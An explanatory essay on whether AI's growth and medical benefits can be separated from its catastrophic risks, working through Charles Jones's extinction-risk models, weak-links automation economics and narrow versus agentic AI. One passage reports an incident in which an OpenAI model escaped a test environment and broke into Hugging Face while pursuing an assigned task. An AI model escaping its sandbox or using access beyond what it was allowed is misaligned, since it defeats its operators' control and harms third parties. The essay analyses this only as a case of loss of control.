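# Can AI's growth and medical benefits be had without its catastrophic risks?

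## What it means to say that the benefits and the risks come together

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machines that perform tasks which normally require human intelligence, such as writing text or recognising images. Most of today's systems are computer models that learn from large amounts of data. Many economists and AI developers expect more capable systems to raise incomes, speed up research and help cure diseases. Some of them also think these systems carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Writers on the subject often rely on the bundling claim, the premise that society must either accept AI's large benefits and catastrophic risks together or refuse both.

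In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compared AI's promise with that of electricity and the internet, and its danger with that of nuclear weapons. He wrote that "these possibilities — however likely or unlikely — are correlated". In his view, a world in which AI brings "profound increases in living standards" is also the one that "seems most likely to pose existential risk". He was more tentative in a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, where he said, "Maybe those two things go together."

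Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, made the point more sharply in a July 2026 essay for Persuasion, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. The essay responds to Andrea Miotti's call for an international treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Kaplan grants that people could use AI to design deadly and contagious viruses, but he asks about "using the same AIs to rapidly develop countervailing vaccines", which a ban that prevented the first use would also prevent.

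Neither Jones nor Kaplan fully holds the bundling claim. Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks what society should pay to make it safer. Its baseline supposes that enough spending could remove half of a 1 percent extinction risk, but it also tests every share from none to all, which suggests how uncertain the figure is. Kaplan wants governments to regulate what people do with AI instead of capping its capabilities, so he must think regulators can stop people from using it to make a virus while letting them use it to make a vaccine. Either position leads to the bundling claim only if no such measure works well enough, and that needs separate evidence.

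### Correlation, common cause and shared path

People who say that the benefits and risks come together may mean any of three things.

Correlation is the weakest sense in which the benefits and risks come together. Nobody knows how capable AI will become. If progress stalls, the world gets little extra growth and little extra danger; if it continues, both become likelier. This is roughly what Jones asserts, and it leaves open whether one system produces both. Suppose machine learning research goes very well, and one company builds self-driving cars while another builds a model that breaks into computer networks. Both outcomes were likelier than if the research had failed, but different systems produce them, so a law against the hacking model would leave the cars on the road.

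Self-driving cars are a real example of a benefit that does not require superintelligence, which is what Miotti opposes, although Kaplan's essay uses them to argue the opposite case. More than a million people die in road accidents every year, and Kaplan expects self-driving vehicles to cut that number by 80 to 90 percent. He writes that the technology that makes this possible is precisely the one his opponents attack, but that is true only if "the technology" means machine learning as a whole.

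Common cause is the stronger claim that the same capability produces the benefit and the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says of today's broad systems that "the same capabilities that make these systems useful also create new risks". Its plainest example is software, where a system that writes working code also helps people write malware. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. An intruder can use such a list of flaws as easily as an engineer who wants to repair them, so a developer cannot remove the skill for one and keep it for the other. Knowledge or equipment that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends is usually called dual use. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) extends the idea to science in general, arguing that deeper understanding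 leads to technologies that confer "ever more power to both improve and damage the world".

A common cause does not prove that the benefits and the risks must come together. The engineer may get the list of flaws a month before the intruder does, or the intruder may never get it.

The third meaning, a shared path, concerns institutions. The same firms, money and research produce both the benefit and the danger, even if the two end up in different products. For example, a company might sell software that transcribes doctors' notes and spend the profit on training a system that acts on its own for weeks at a time. The software endangers nobody, but it funds a system that might. Sam Altman, who went on to lead OpenAI, described such a path in 2015. SIEPR recalls him saying that AI would probably destroy the world, but that people would build "great companies" with machine learning first.

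Much of Kaplan's case against a ban rests on the claim that AI's benefits and risks come from the same research. He argues that no test separates research towards superintelligence from other advanced research, and that satellite pictures of a data centre don't show whether its computers are training a model or streaming films, so an effective ban would have to stop all of the research. The lack of a test is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to draw a legal line. The satellite argument seems weaker, because a data centre that streams films delivers its benefit without training anything. Regulators would need a way to find out what the computers are doing, which is hard but would sacrifice much less than closing the data centre.

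### Which benefit, and which danger

The economic benefit of AI could be a higher level of income or a faster rate of growth. If AI gave every worker a one-time 10 percent increase in productivity, income would end up 10 percent higher and then grow at its old pace. Faster growth would be a much larger benefit. US growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, and income per person has doubled over the past 40 years. Jones calculates that at 10 percent a year, incomes would rise more than fifty-fold in the same time.

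A higher level of output and faster growth probably require different kinds of AI. AI that assists with existing jobs could deliver the higher level. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of "weak links", the essential tasks that limit total output however productive the other tasks become. That could take a long time. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), summarising a lecture on work by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, gives a figure of 75 years before any explosive growth. Jones, who previously wrote that the benefit and the danger are correlated, now thinks that much of the danger may come first. He points out that damage to a single weak link can be very costly, and that a system superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system.

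Lower mortality is a third benefit. Jones treats it separately from income because extra money matters less to people the richer they are, while extra years of life keep their value. He describes those years as being "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. In his model, this greatly affects how much risk people should accept. The distinction also matters for bundling, because a cure for a cancer does not depend on 10 percent growth, and society might get many of the medical gains from systems that do little for the wider economy.

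The dangers are also of two kinds, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system to cause destruction. Loss of control is harm done by AI systems that act against their operators' intentions and that nobody can stop or correct. To illustrate misuse, Jones pictures a data centre full of Nobel-calibre AI biochemists who could invent a virus ten times deadlier and more virulent than smallpox. To illustrate loss of control, he asks how people would feel if they learned that an alien spaceship was on its way to Earth. His picture of the benefits, a hundred million virtual Einsteins and Doudnas working on clean energy and cancer, is nearly the same data centre put to beneficial use. For the misuse of biology, at least, he seems to think that the benefits and the risks have a common cause and are not just correlated.

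Kaplan accepts the risk of misuse but rejects that of loss of control, arguing that computers have no goals beyond what people instruct them to do. He cites an incident in July 2026 in which an OpenAI model escaped a supposedly secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. He says OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards and told it to attempt advanced attacks, and that after escaping, the model simply finished its task and reported the results. This may well show that the model had no ambitions of its own, but loss of control does not require them. A system already meets half of the definition if it pursues an assigned task by means its operators did not want. The other half was not met in this case, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and both companies repaired the flaws.

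Three benefits and two dangers make six pairs, and a measure that separates the benefit from the danger in one pair may not do so in another. A company that sells a model only to vetted hospitals makes misuse harder, but does not protect against a system that acts against the hospitals' intentions. A company that builds a model that only answers questions removes most of the scope for loss of control, but a determined user can still ask the model about pathogens.

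### Narrow, general, tool, agent

A narrow AI system is built for one domain, such as predicting the structures of proteins. A general AI system performs well across most cognitive tasks, including ones it wasn't built for. Experts disagree about which systems count as narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues that classes protein-structure prediction as a narrow capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead lists AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structures of many kinds of biological molecule, as general-purpose, because users can adapt such models to other jobs, like finding where a small molecule will bind. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to any two-way split and propose five levels of generality.

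AlphaFold 3 is narrow if we define narrowness by domain, since all of those jobs lie within molecular biology. The disagreement still matters, because a system confined to one field may do many different tasks within it, and some fields contain dangerous things.

The other distinction concerns what a system does with its abilities. Tool AI answers or computes on request and does not pursue goals of its own in the world. An agent pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions with little supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy, the capacity to act without external direction or control, as a separate dimension from generality, and familiar systems bear them out:

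| | Answers on request | Pursues a goal over many steps |
|---|---|---|
| One domain | A protein-structure predictor | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; a driverless taxi |
| Many domains | ChatGPT in its early form, without tools | A language model that can operate a computer |

The boundaries between the columns are not sharp. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) does not count a system as an agent if it only turns an input into an output, however complex it is, but finds some degree of agency in a robot vacuum cleaner. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) classes ChatGPT alone as not agentic, but calls a system agentic if it receives a research question and then searches for papers, filters them and summarises the findings. The same underlying model could be agentic or not, depending on the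 software that a company builds around it. So a promise to keep AI narrow does not guarantee that it will be passive, and designers can restrict a system's autonomy without narrowing the range of tasks it can do.

### Four ways to separate, and four questions

People have tried or proposed to separate AI's benefits from its dangers by changing what a system can do, who may use it, how people work with it or when developers build it.

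Separation by capability means building a system that has the useful skill but not the dangerous one. It is the cleanest option when the two skills are correlated without sharing a cause, and the hardest when they share one.

When the same capability can be used for both benefit and harm, developers can still choose who gets it. Through tiered access, they can give different users different capabilities of the same model. This depends on the developer keeping control of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

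Another way to separate the benefits from the risks is to keep people involved in the work. AI can be used for augmentation, which makes people more productive at work they still do, rather than automation, in which machines take over their tasks. A hospital or a bank can also require staff to review and approve each action before the system carries it out. Keeping people involved slows the work, and if very fast growth requires machines to replace people at nearly every task, it could also prevent that growth.

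Timing is the most disputed of the four. Jones cites Acemoglu and Lensman, who show that it can be best to delay a transformative technology whose harms are irreversible. He also cites Aschenbrenner and Trammell, who suggest that faster growth may be safer because it shortens a "time of perils" in which humanity is advanced enough to face great risks but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on protection. The disagreement is largely about whether safety comes from waiting and learning or from wealth.

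Four questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a breast-screening program and a nuclear reactor:

1. Which benefit is at stake?
2. Which capability produces it?
3. Which danger does that capability carry?
4. What separation did people achieve, or could they achieve?

Kaplan answers three of these questions clearly in his vaccine example. The benefit is lower mortality, the capability is biological design, and the danger is misuse. On the fourth, he proposes an international statement that designing such viruses is unacceptable and calls in general terms for regulating harmful uses, but he does not explain how either would stop someone who already had the model.

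## An economic model that weighs growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked when society should continue with AI and when it should stop. The article grew out of a 2023 working paper in which he described AI's promise and danger as correlated. Jones built two models, one in which society chooses how long to use a dangerous AI system and another in which it makes a one-time choice about whether to adopt such a system.

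### How long to use a dangerous system

In the simpler model, each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to use AI. Consumption per person grows by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance of survival falls to e^(−δT). To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors' consumption stays constant from then on.

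Suppose society is considering one more year of use. The benefit is that everybody's consumption will be higher by g, permanently. The cost is a probability δ of losing every future year of life. To compare the two, Jones needs a price for a year of life, and he takes it from the usual American figures. A 40-year-old with 40 years left has a life worth about $10 million, which comes to $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. He calls this ratio v. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as δ times v is smaller than g, so society should stop when

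v = g/δ

Population size and the discount rate (how much less the future counts than the present) do not affect the comparison, because they multiply the losses and the gains by the same factor.

If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, g/δ is 10. The value of a year of life, v, starts at 6, so society should switch the system on and run it until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. If the annual risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is already below v, so society should never switch it on. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up". He chose 10 percent growth, five times the American average, to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

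How long v takes to climb from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists represent with a parameter, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before it, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Houlden calculates this ceiling in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a plain-language guide to the paper. If death scores 0 and a year of average American life scores 6, the maximum is 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3. Infinite wealth would then make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now in the first case, and a twelfth better in the second.

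How long society should run the AI depends heavily on γ. With γ at 1 and a 1 percent annual risk, it should run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a one in three risk of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. With γ at 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years.

There are good reasons to think γ is above 1. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar measure of welfare and try values from 0.7 to 2. They prefer values above 1, which most estimates of individual risk aversion support. Jones adds that when γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion he finds unappealing.

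The people who decide may have different preferences, though. Growiec and Prettner think the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusual appetite for risk. Poor people also have more reason to take risks than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. According to SIEPR, Jones suggests poorer countries may therefore be more willing than the United States to accept AI's risks.

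### One decision and one risk

The richer model does not require a guess at the annual risk. Society decides whether to adopt AI, which carries a one-time probability of extinction at adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year. AI may also halve the death rate to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

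An imaginary social planner, who chooses on everyone's behalf, adds up the wellbeing of all the people who will live in each future and counts later years for less. The planner adopts AI if its future, multiplied by the chance of surviving to enjoy it, is worth more than the future without AI. From this Jones calculates a risk cutoff, the highest one-time probability of extinction at which the model still favours using AI:

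cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

With Jones's values and γ at 2, the formula for welfare becomes

welfare = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

where m is the annual death rate and g is the growth rate. The 0.01 is the planner's discount rate minus the birth rate. The first term is what the future would be worth if everybody already lived at the ceiling of 7. The second term subtracts the shortfall caused by people not being infinitely rich.

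Without AI, the first term is 350 and the shortfall is 25, so welfare is 325. Growth of 10 percent a year cuts the shortfall to about 8, which raises welfare to 341.7. Because that gain is only about 5 percent, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk is 4.9 percent. Growth can only reduce the shortfall, while a lower death rate raises the much larger first term. If AI also halves mortality, the first term rises to 467, welfare to 458.0, and the cutoff to 29.0 percent.

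Jones's cutoffs for the various cases are as follows. The last two columns describe a "singularity", in which AI makes consumption infinite immediately.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

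At γ of 2 or 3, halving mortality raises the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk far more than going from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption does. A planner with γ at 3 would refuse infinite consumption at a 3 percent chance of extinction, but would accept a one in four chance to double lifespans.

In the singularity case with γ at 2, a planner who cares more about future generations is more cautious if there is no medical gain, but less cautious if there is one. When Jones lowers the discount rate without the medical gain, the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because a more valuable future is at stake. With the medical gain, it rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because future people benefit from longer lives too, and a planner who barely discounts the future counts nearly all of them.

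Part of this effect comes from holding the birth rate constant, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In Jones's second example, the number of births each year is constant instead. If everyone lives twice as long, the population eventually doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing without discounting would still accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction.

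### Where the model assumes the bundling claim

The planner must either "permanently deploy AI or never deploy it at all", as Houlden puts it. Deployment brings growth, longer lives and the danger of extinction, and never deploying AI brings none of them. Because the model assumes that the benefits and the danger come together, it cannot be used to test whether they can be separated.

Jones puts the growth and medical gains together because he thinks an AI capable of raising growth to 10 percent "would surely create innovations that also reduce mortality". This seems plausible, but it doesn't imply that only an AI that powerful could improve medicine, which the two-option choice also requires. Jones's own examples of AI's early medical promise are protein folding, drug discovery and the evaluation of images, and developers have pursued all three with specialised systems.

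Growiec and Prettner describe a similar choice. In their account, humanity can be sure of surviving only if it gives up transformative AI (AI that does every economically valuable task better than people) or if such AI never takes over the important decisions. In either case it also gives up the enormous growth, because human decisions would hold the economy back. Their argument is about growth, so even if it is right, it doesn't show that curing heart disease requires an AI takeover.

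The simple model has a cruder version of the same problem, because growth stops when the AI is off. Houlden instead spread the risk over time and allowed 2 percent growth after society shuts the AI down, which gives people less reason to gamble on using it. With γ close to 1, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, the best length of use fell from 37 years to 15. With a higher γ, the effect was smaller or absent, but the changes never made the dangerous system more attractive.

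### Adding a safe medical option

The same reasoning applies much more strongly to mortality, which accounts for most of the benefit in the model. Suppose the planner has a third option, a narrow medical AI that halves the death rate, leaves growth at 2 percent and carries no risk of extinction. The results below use Jones's formula and parameter values, with γ set at 2, but do not appear in his paper.

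| Option | Growth | Annual death rate | Welfare if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 1% | 325.0 |
| Narrow medical AI | 2% | 0.5% | 438.1 |
| Full AI | 10% | 0.5% | 458.0 |

Full AI is still the best outcome for anyone who survives it, but the narrow system provides 113 of the 133 points by which full AI beats having no AI, or about 85 percent of the gain. The planner must now decide how much risk to accept for the remaining 20 points. Setting (1 − δ) × 458.0 equal to 438.1 gives a maximum acceptable risk of 4.3 percent, compared with 29.0 percent when the only alternative was no AI.

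The new cutoff is slightly below the 4.9 percent that Jones found for growth alone, because people would live twice as long and extinction would therefore destroy more.

The result survives some changes of assumption better than others:

| Assumptions | Cutoff for full AI compared with no AI | Cutoff for full AI compared with narrow medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 29.0% | 4.3% |
| γ = 3 | 26.5% | 1.6% |
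| γ = 1.01 | 57.2% | 40.3% |
| γ = 2, infinite consumption | 30.4% | 6.1% |
| γ = 2, infinite consumption, less discounting | 91.2% | 0.3% |
| γ = 2, narrow AI delivers half the cut in mortality | 29.0% | 18.5% |
| γ = 2, narrow AI carries a 2% extinction risk | 29.0% | 6.3% |

The result changes most in the case with less discounting, where the planner cares a great deal about the future. This planner would accept a 91 percent chance of extinction if AI were the only way to halve mortality, but only about a third of 1 percent if there were another way. The willingness to accept the higher risk came entirely from the assumption that there was no alternative to AI.

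The option makes much less difference when γ is close to 1. Someone with those preferences always values getting richer, so they would accept a 40 percent chance of extinction for 10 percent growth even after medicine has doubled life expectancy. To turn down that risk, they would need a safe source of growth too.

The result holds even if the narrow system carries a small risk. The choice between the two systems depends roughly on the difference between their risks, so a 2 percent risk from narrow AI raises the cutoff for full AI by about 2 percentage points. In the model, the medical gain justifies accepting risk from whichever system provides it. If the narrow system were the only way to halve mortality, a risk of up to 25.8 percent from it would be acceptable.

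None of this shows that narrow AI could halve mortality, which depends on what specialised medical systems achieve in practice. Halving mortality would be very hard. Even a complete cure for cancer would leave life expectancy far short of 200 years.

One good reply from people who believe that general capability drives medical progress is that someone must still test a new drug, manufacture it and get it to patients. A system that speeds up only discovery might therefore hardly change the death rate. If narrow AI delivered a fifth of the reduction, lowering mortality from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, the cutoff for full AI would be 25.2 percent, close to Jones's original figure.

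The other reply is that general AI might reduce mortality more than narrow AI. The calculation so far assumes that both halve it. Suppose instead that narrow AI halves mortality but general AI cuts it by three quarters, to 0.25 percent. The cutoff for general AI then rises from 4.3 percent to 20.5 percent, because the dangerous system again offers extra years of life that narrow AI can't. The case for a large gamble therefore weakens only if general AI would add little to the medical benefits of narrow AI, however large those are.

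*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) rests on a similar assumption when it compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary ageing and death. Considering mainly the interests of people alive today, Bostrom finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A patient may well be right to choose dangerous surgery when nothing else will help. But if a safer treatment would give most of the same extra years, the surgery is worth its risks only if it adds enough benefit beyond that treatment.

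### What the model leaves out

Jones did not offer his figures as advice on whether to shut AI down, and he lists several things his model leaves out, including any extra harm from extinction itself. His planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equal to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, since each person faces the same risk in both cases. Many people think the second is worse, and a planner who agreed with them would set lower cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this instinct has an evolutionary reason, which is that extinction, unlike an individual's death, leaves no children to carry on.

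In the model, growth jumps to 10 percent and mortality halves as soon as society adopts AI. If weak links delayed the growth until decades after the risk, as Jones now thinks they might, the planner would discount the growth more heavily, and the cutoffs would fall again.

The model also omits spending on safety, a more hopeful omission because such spending could reduce the risk itself. If full AI carried an 8 percent risk, it would exceed the 4.3 percent that is tolerable when the alternative is a successful narrow system. If researchers could halve that risk to 4 percent, full AI would pass the test and society could have every benefit in the model. This would separate the benefits from the risks in a different way, because developers would keep the general system and remove part of its danger.

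In a 2025 paper, Jones estimates how much society should spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. In the baseline case, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk for a decade. In most of his scenarios the right amount is at least 1 percent, even if people care nothing for future generations. The exceptions are mostly cases where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

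His 2023 paper also leaves out the option of delay. Waiting could lower the risk before society takes it, but the value of the extra time depends on how productive safety research is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats that productivity as unknown.

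## Whether very fast growth requires automating nearly every task

Jones's risk cutoffs assume that growth jumps to 10 percent a year as soon as society adopts AI. Some economists expect a change on that scale. McKendrick (2026) reports that nearly 1,800 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, have endorsed a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time.

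If a few specialised systems could produce very fast growth, society could build those and leave the dangerous ones alone, which would count against the bundling claim. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that growth speeds up only slowly until machines have taken over almost every task, which makes it unlikely that a few specialised systems would be enough.

### Why the scarcest task limits output

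In their model, making anything requires many tasks, and either a person or a machine can do each one. Firms automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a person. But every task is essential, so a car factory with unlimited welding and nobody to install the wiring produces no cars.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, so it determines how much a shortage of one task reduces output. If σ is 1 or more, an infinite supply of a single task would make total output infinite. If σ is below 1, every task is a weak link, meaning that a shortage of it limits total output however plentiful the other tasks are.

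When σ is 0.5, the total output Y depends on the output of each task in a simple way:

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ

The same arithmetic describes a job whose steps follow one another. If a job has ten one-hour steps and a machine makes five of them instantaneous, the job takes five hours instead of ten and output doubles. If the machine makes nine of them instantaneous, output rises tenfold. In general, making tasks free multiplies output by 1/(1−s), where s is their share of total costs. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer.

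For other values of σ, Jones and Tonetti raise 1/(1−s) to the power σ/(1−σ). Their own baseline is 0.3, which makes the gains smaller still. The table shows how many times larger output becomes:

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
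| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

In these figures, the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the gains would be larger. With σ at 0.5, making half of all tasks free would quadruple output instead of doubling it. The actual gain is probably somewhere in between, because a programmer can retrain as an electrician, but retraining takes time.

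The formula can also quantify "nearly every task". In Jones's earlier model, which compounds growth continuously, 40 years of 10 percent growth make people about 55 times richer. To produce that gain with σ at 0.5, machines would have to do for free tasks that make up 98 percent of costs if the displaced workers stayed idle, or 87 percent if they all moved to other tasks. With σ at 0.3, the figures are 99.99 percent and 94 percent. Jones and Tonetti don't make this calculation, but it follows from their model.

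All of this depends on σ being well below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of studies that estimates the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.3, and other work that finds values from 0.4 to 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of firms automating new tasks. σ should be lower because it is defined with the list of automated tasks held fixed.

They also point out that the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3 percent in the dot-com boom to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought enough of it to raise that share. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay asks whether anyone in 1970, told how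 cheap computing would become, would have predicted another half-century of 2 percent growth.

### How much automation has contributed so far

To measure the effect of past automation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines did in each decade since 1950. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for what they call their "heroic measurement". The tool listed a hundred or more essential tasks for each industry, all of which people already did in 1950, and estimated what fraction of each task machines did at ten-year intervals.

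By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti combined these shares with official data on total factor productivity, the output growth not explained by extra workers and capital. They also assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks for which human labour is most expensive. They concluded that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

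They then imagined that automation had stopped in 1950, with machines still improving but only at the tasks they already did. In that case, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023, so most of that growth came from giving machines new tasks. The better machines become at a fixed set of tasks, the less those tasks matter to total output, just as speeding up a step that already takes a few seconds hardly shortens the whole job.

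The 87 percent figure depends heavily on its assumptions. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without further automation. The ChatGPT estimates matter even more. If the true pace of automation was half the ChatGPT estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. The thought experiment also assumes that inventors would have worked on the same things if they could not automate anything new.

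Machines took over roughly half of all tasks in 73 years, while American growth stayed near 2 percent a year. Even if ChatGPT's numbers were wrong by a wide margin, a great deal of partial automation did not speed up growth.

### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. This feedback tends to accelerate growth, while the weak links slow it.

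In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been with constant growth. In the other, machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060.

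No real economy can have infinite income. Income becomes infinite in the model because human labour is the only thing there that can limit output. On a Stanford podcast that McDowell (2026) wrote up, Jones said that land and natural resources could be weak links too.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, explosive growth in the long run requires automating nearly every task, though not literally all of them. If about 3 percent of tasks always require a person, growth accelerates for decades and then falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. It can also explode if the share of tasks that require a person shrinks towards zero without reaching it, provided that machines improve fast enough.

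Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary, and its figures have changed between versions. Machines' lead fell from at least 5 percentage points a year in the February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), to 3 in March. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a February lecture, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation. Growth by 2040 in the fast case rose from 9.6 percent in the March paper to 13 percent in slides Jones showed in May. The dates and percentages are therefore best read as illustrations, though growth takes decades to explode in every version.

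### Disagreements about speed

Some economists expect much less growth over the next ten years than the fast simulation produces. Jones and Tonetti cite the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points. After ten years, output would be about 1 percent higher on Acemoglu's estimate and 7 percent higher on theirs.

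In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects might be slow because companies must first turn new methods into products, and people and organisations must then change how they work. With electricity, this took decades. If they are right, a rapid rise in what AI can do won't bring an equally rapid rise in income. But an estimate for the first ten years doesn't show what would happen once machines did nearly every task.

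Bayesian Investor, a critic who heard Jones speak, predicts in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040 and that robots will match a typical person at general labour by about 2030. The post also objects to the model's fixed list of tasks. Machines may never play professional sport or care for people with dementia, but perhaps the economy can grow very fast without more of either.

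The objection to the fixed list is reasonable. Jones and Tonetti admit that allowing new goods with new tasks would be a useful extension, although they expect many of the same results. The forecast is weaker, because it extends a trend in computer-based work to physical work, where robots have achieved much less. The critic mainly disputes the date, since a world with 30 percent growth in 2040 is still one in which robots do most human labour.

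The critic also argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, which seems only partly right. If energy became the scarce input, for example, σ would determine how much the shortage held back everything else. But an energy shortage could be eased faster than a shortage of skilled adults, because machines can build power stations.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) suggests several ways to update the model. In the model, new ideas help all tasks in a fixed pattern, but companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at bottlenecks. AI agents might also act as digital workers whose supply grows with investment.

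Coey's most important suggestion for the bundling claim is that people and machines could do the bottleneck tasks together. Jones and Tonetti assume that computers don't make people better at the tasks people still do. Their model therefore leaves out much of what augmentation would contribute, so it can't show that augmentation is unable to raise growth.

Augmentation would still have to raise people's productivity extraordinarily fast to produce explosive growth. If some tasks always need a person, long-run growth in the model equals the rate at which people get better at those tasks. For 10 percent growth, AI would have to make people 10 percent more productive every year at jobs like running a kindergarten classroom, so that one teacher could do the work of about two after seven years and about four after fifteen. A more realistic goal is to help people improve by 2 or 3 percent a year,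 which would keep growth near or slightly above its historical rate even if some tasks were never automated.

### Whether automated research would be enough

A more direct challenge to the weak-links argument is that society might need to automate only research. If AI produced a flood of inventions, growth might speed up while people kept most of their jobs.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reject the view that most of AI's value will come from automating research. They calculate that public and private research and development accounted for only about 20 percent of the growth in US output per hour between 1988 and 2022. About half came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The United States also spends about 20 times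 as much on labour overall as on research labour.

Research may be worth more than Erdil and Barnett's estimate counts, because an invention's benefits spread far beyond the company that paid for it. They therefore recalculate on the assumption that research drives all productivity growth. A 1 percent increase in research spending then raises output by about 0.3 percent, while a 1 percent increase in labour raises it by 0.6 percent. Broad automation still raises output more than automating research does, but the gap is much smaller than in their original calculation.

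They also concede that a technology used only to fully automate research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. That could be enough to double or triple the US growth rate without automating the work in every shop and school.

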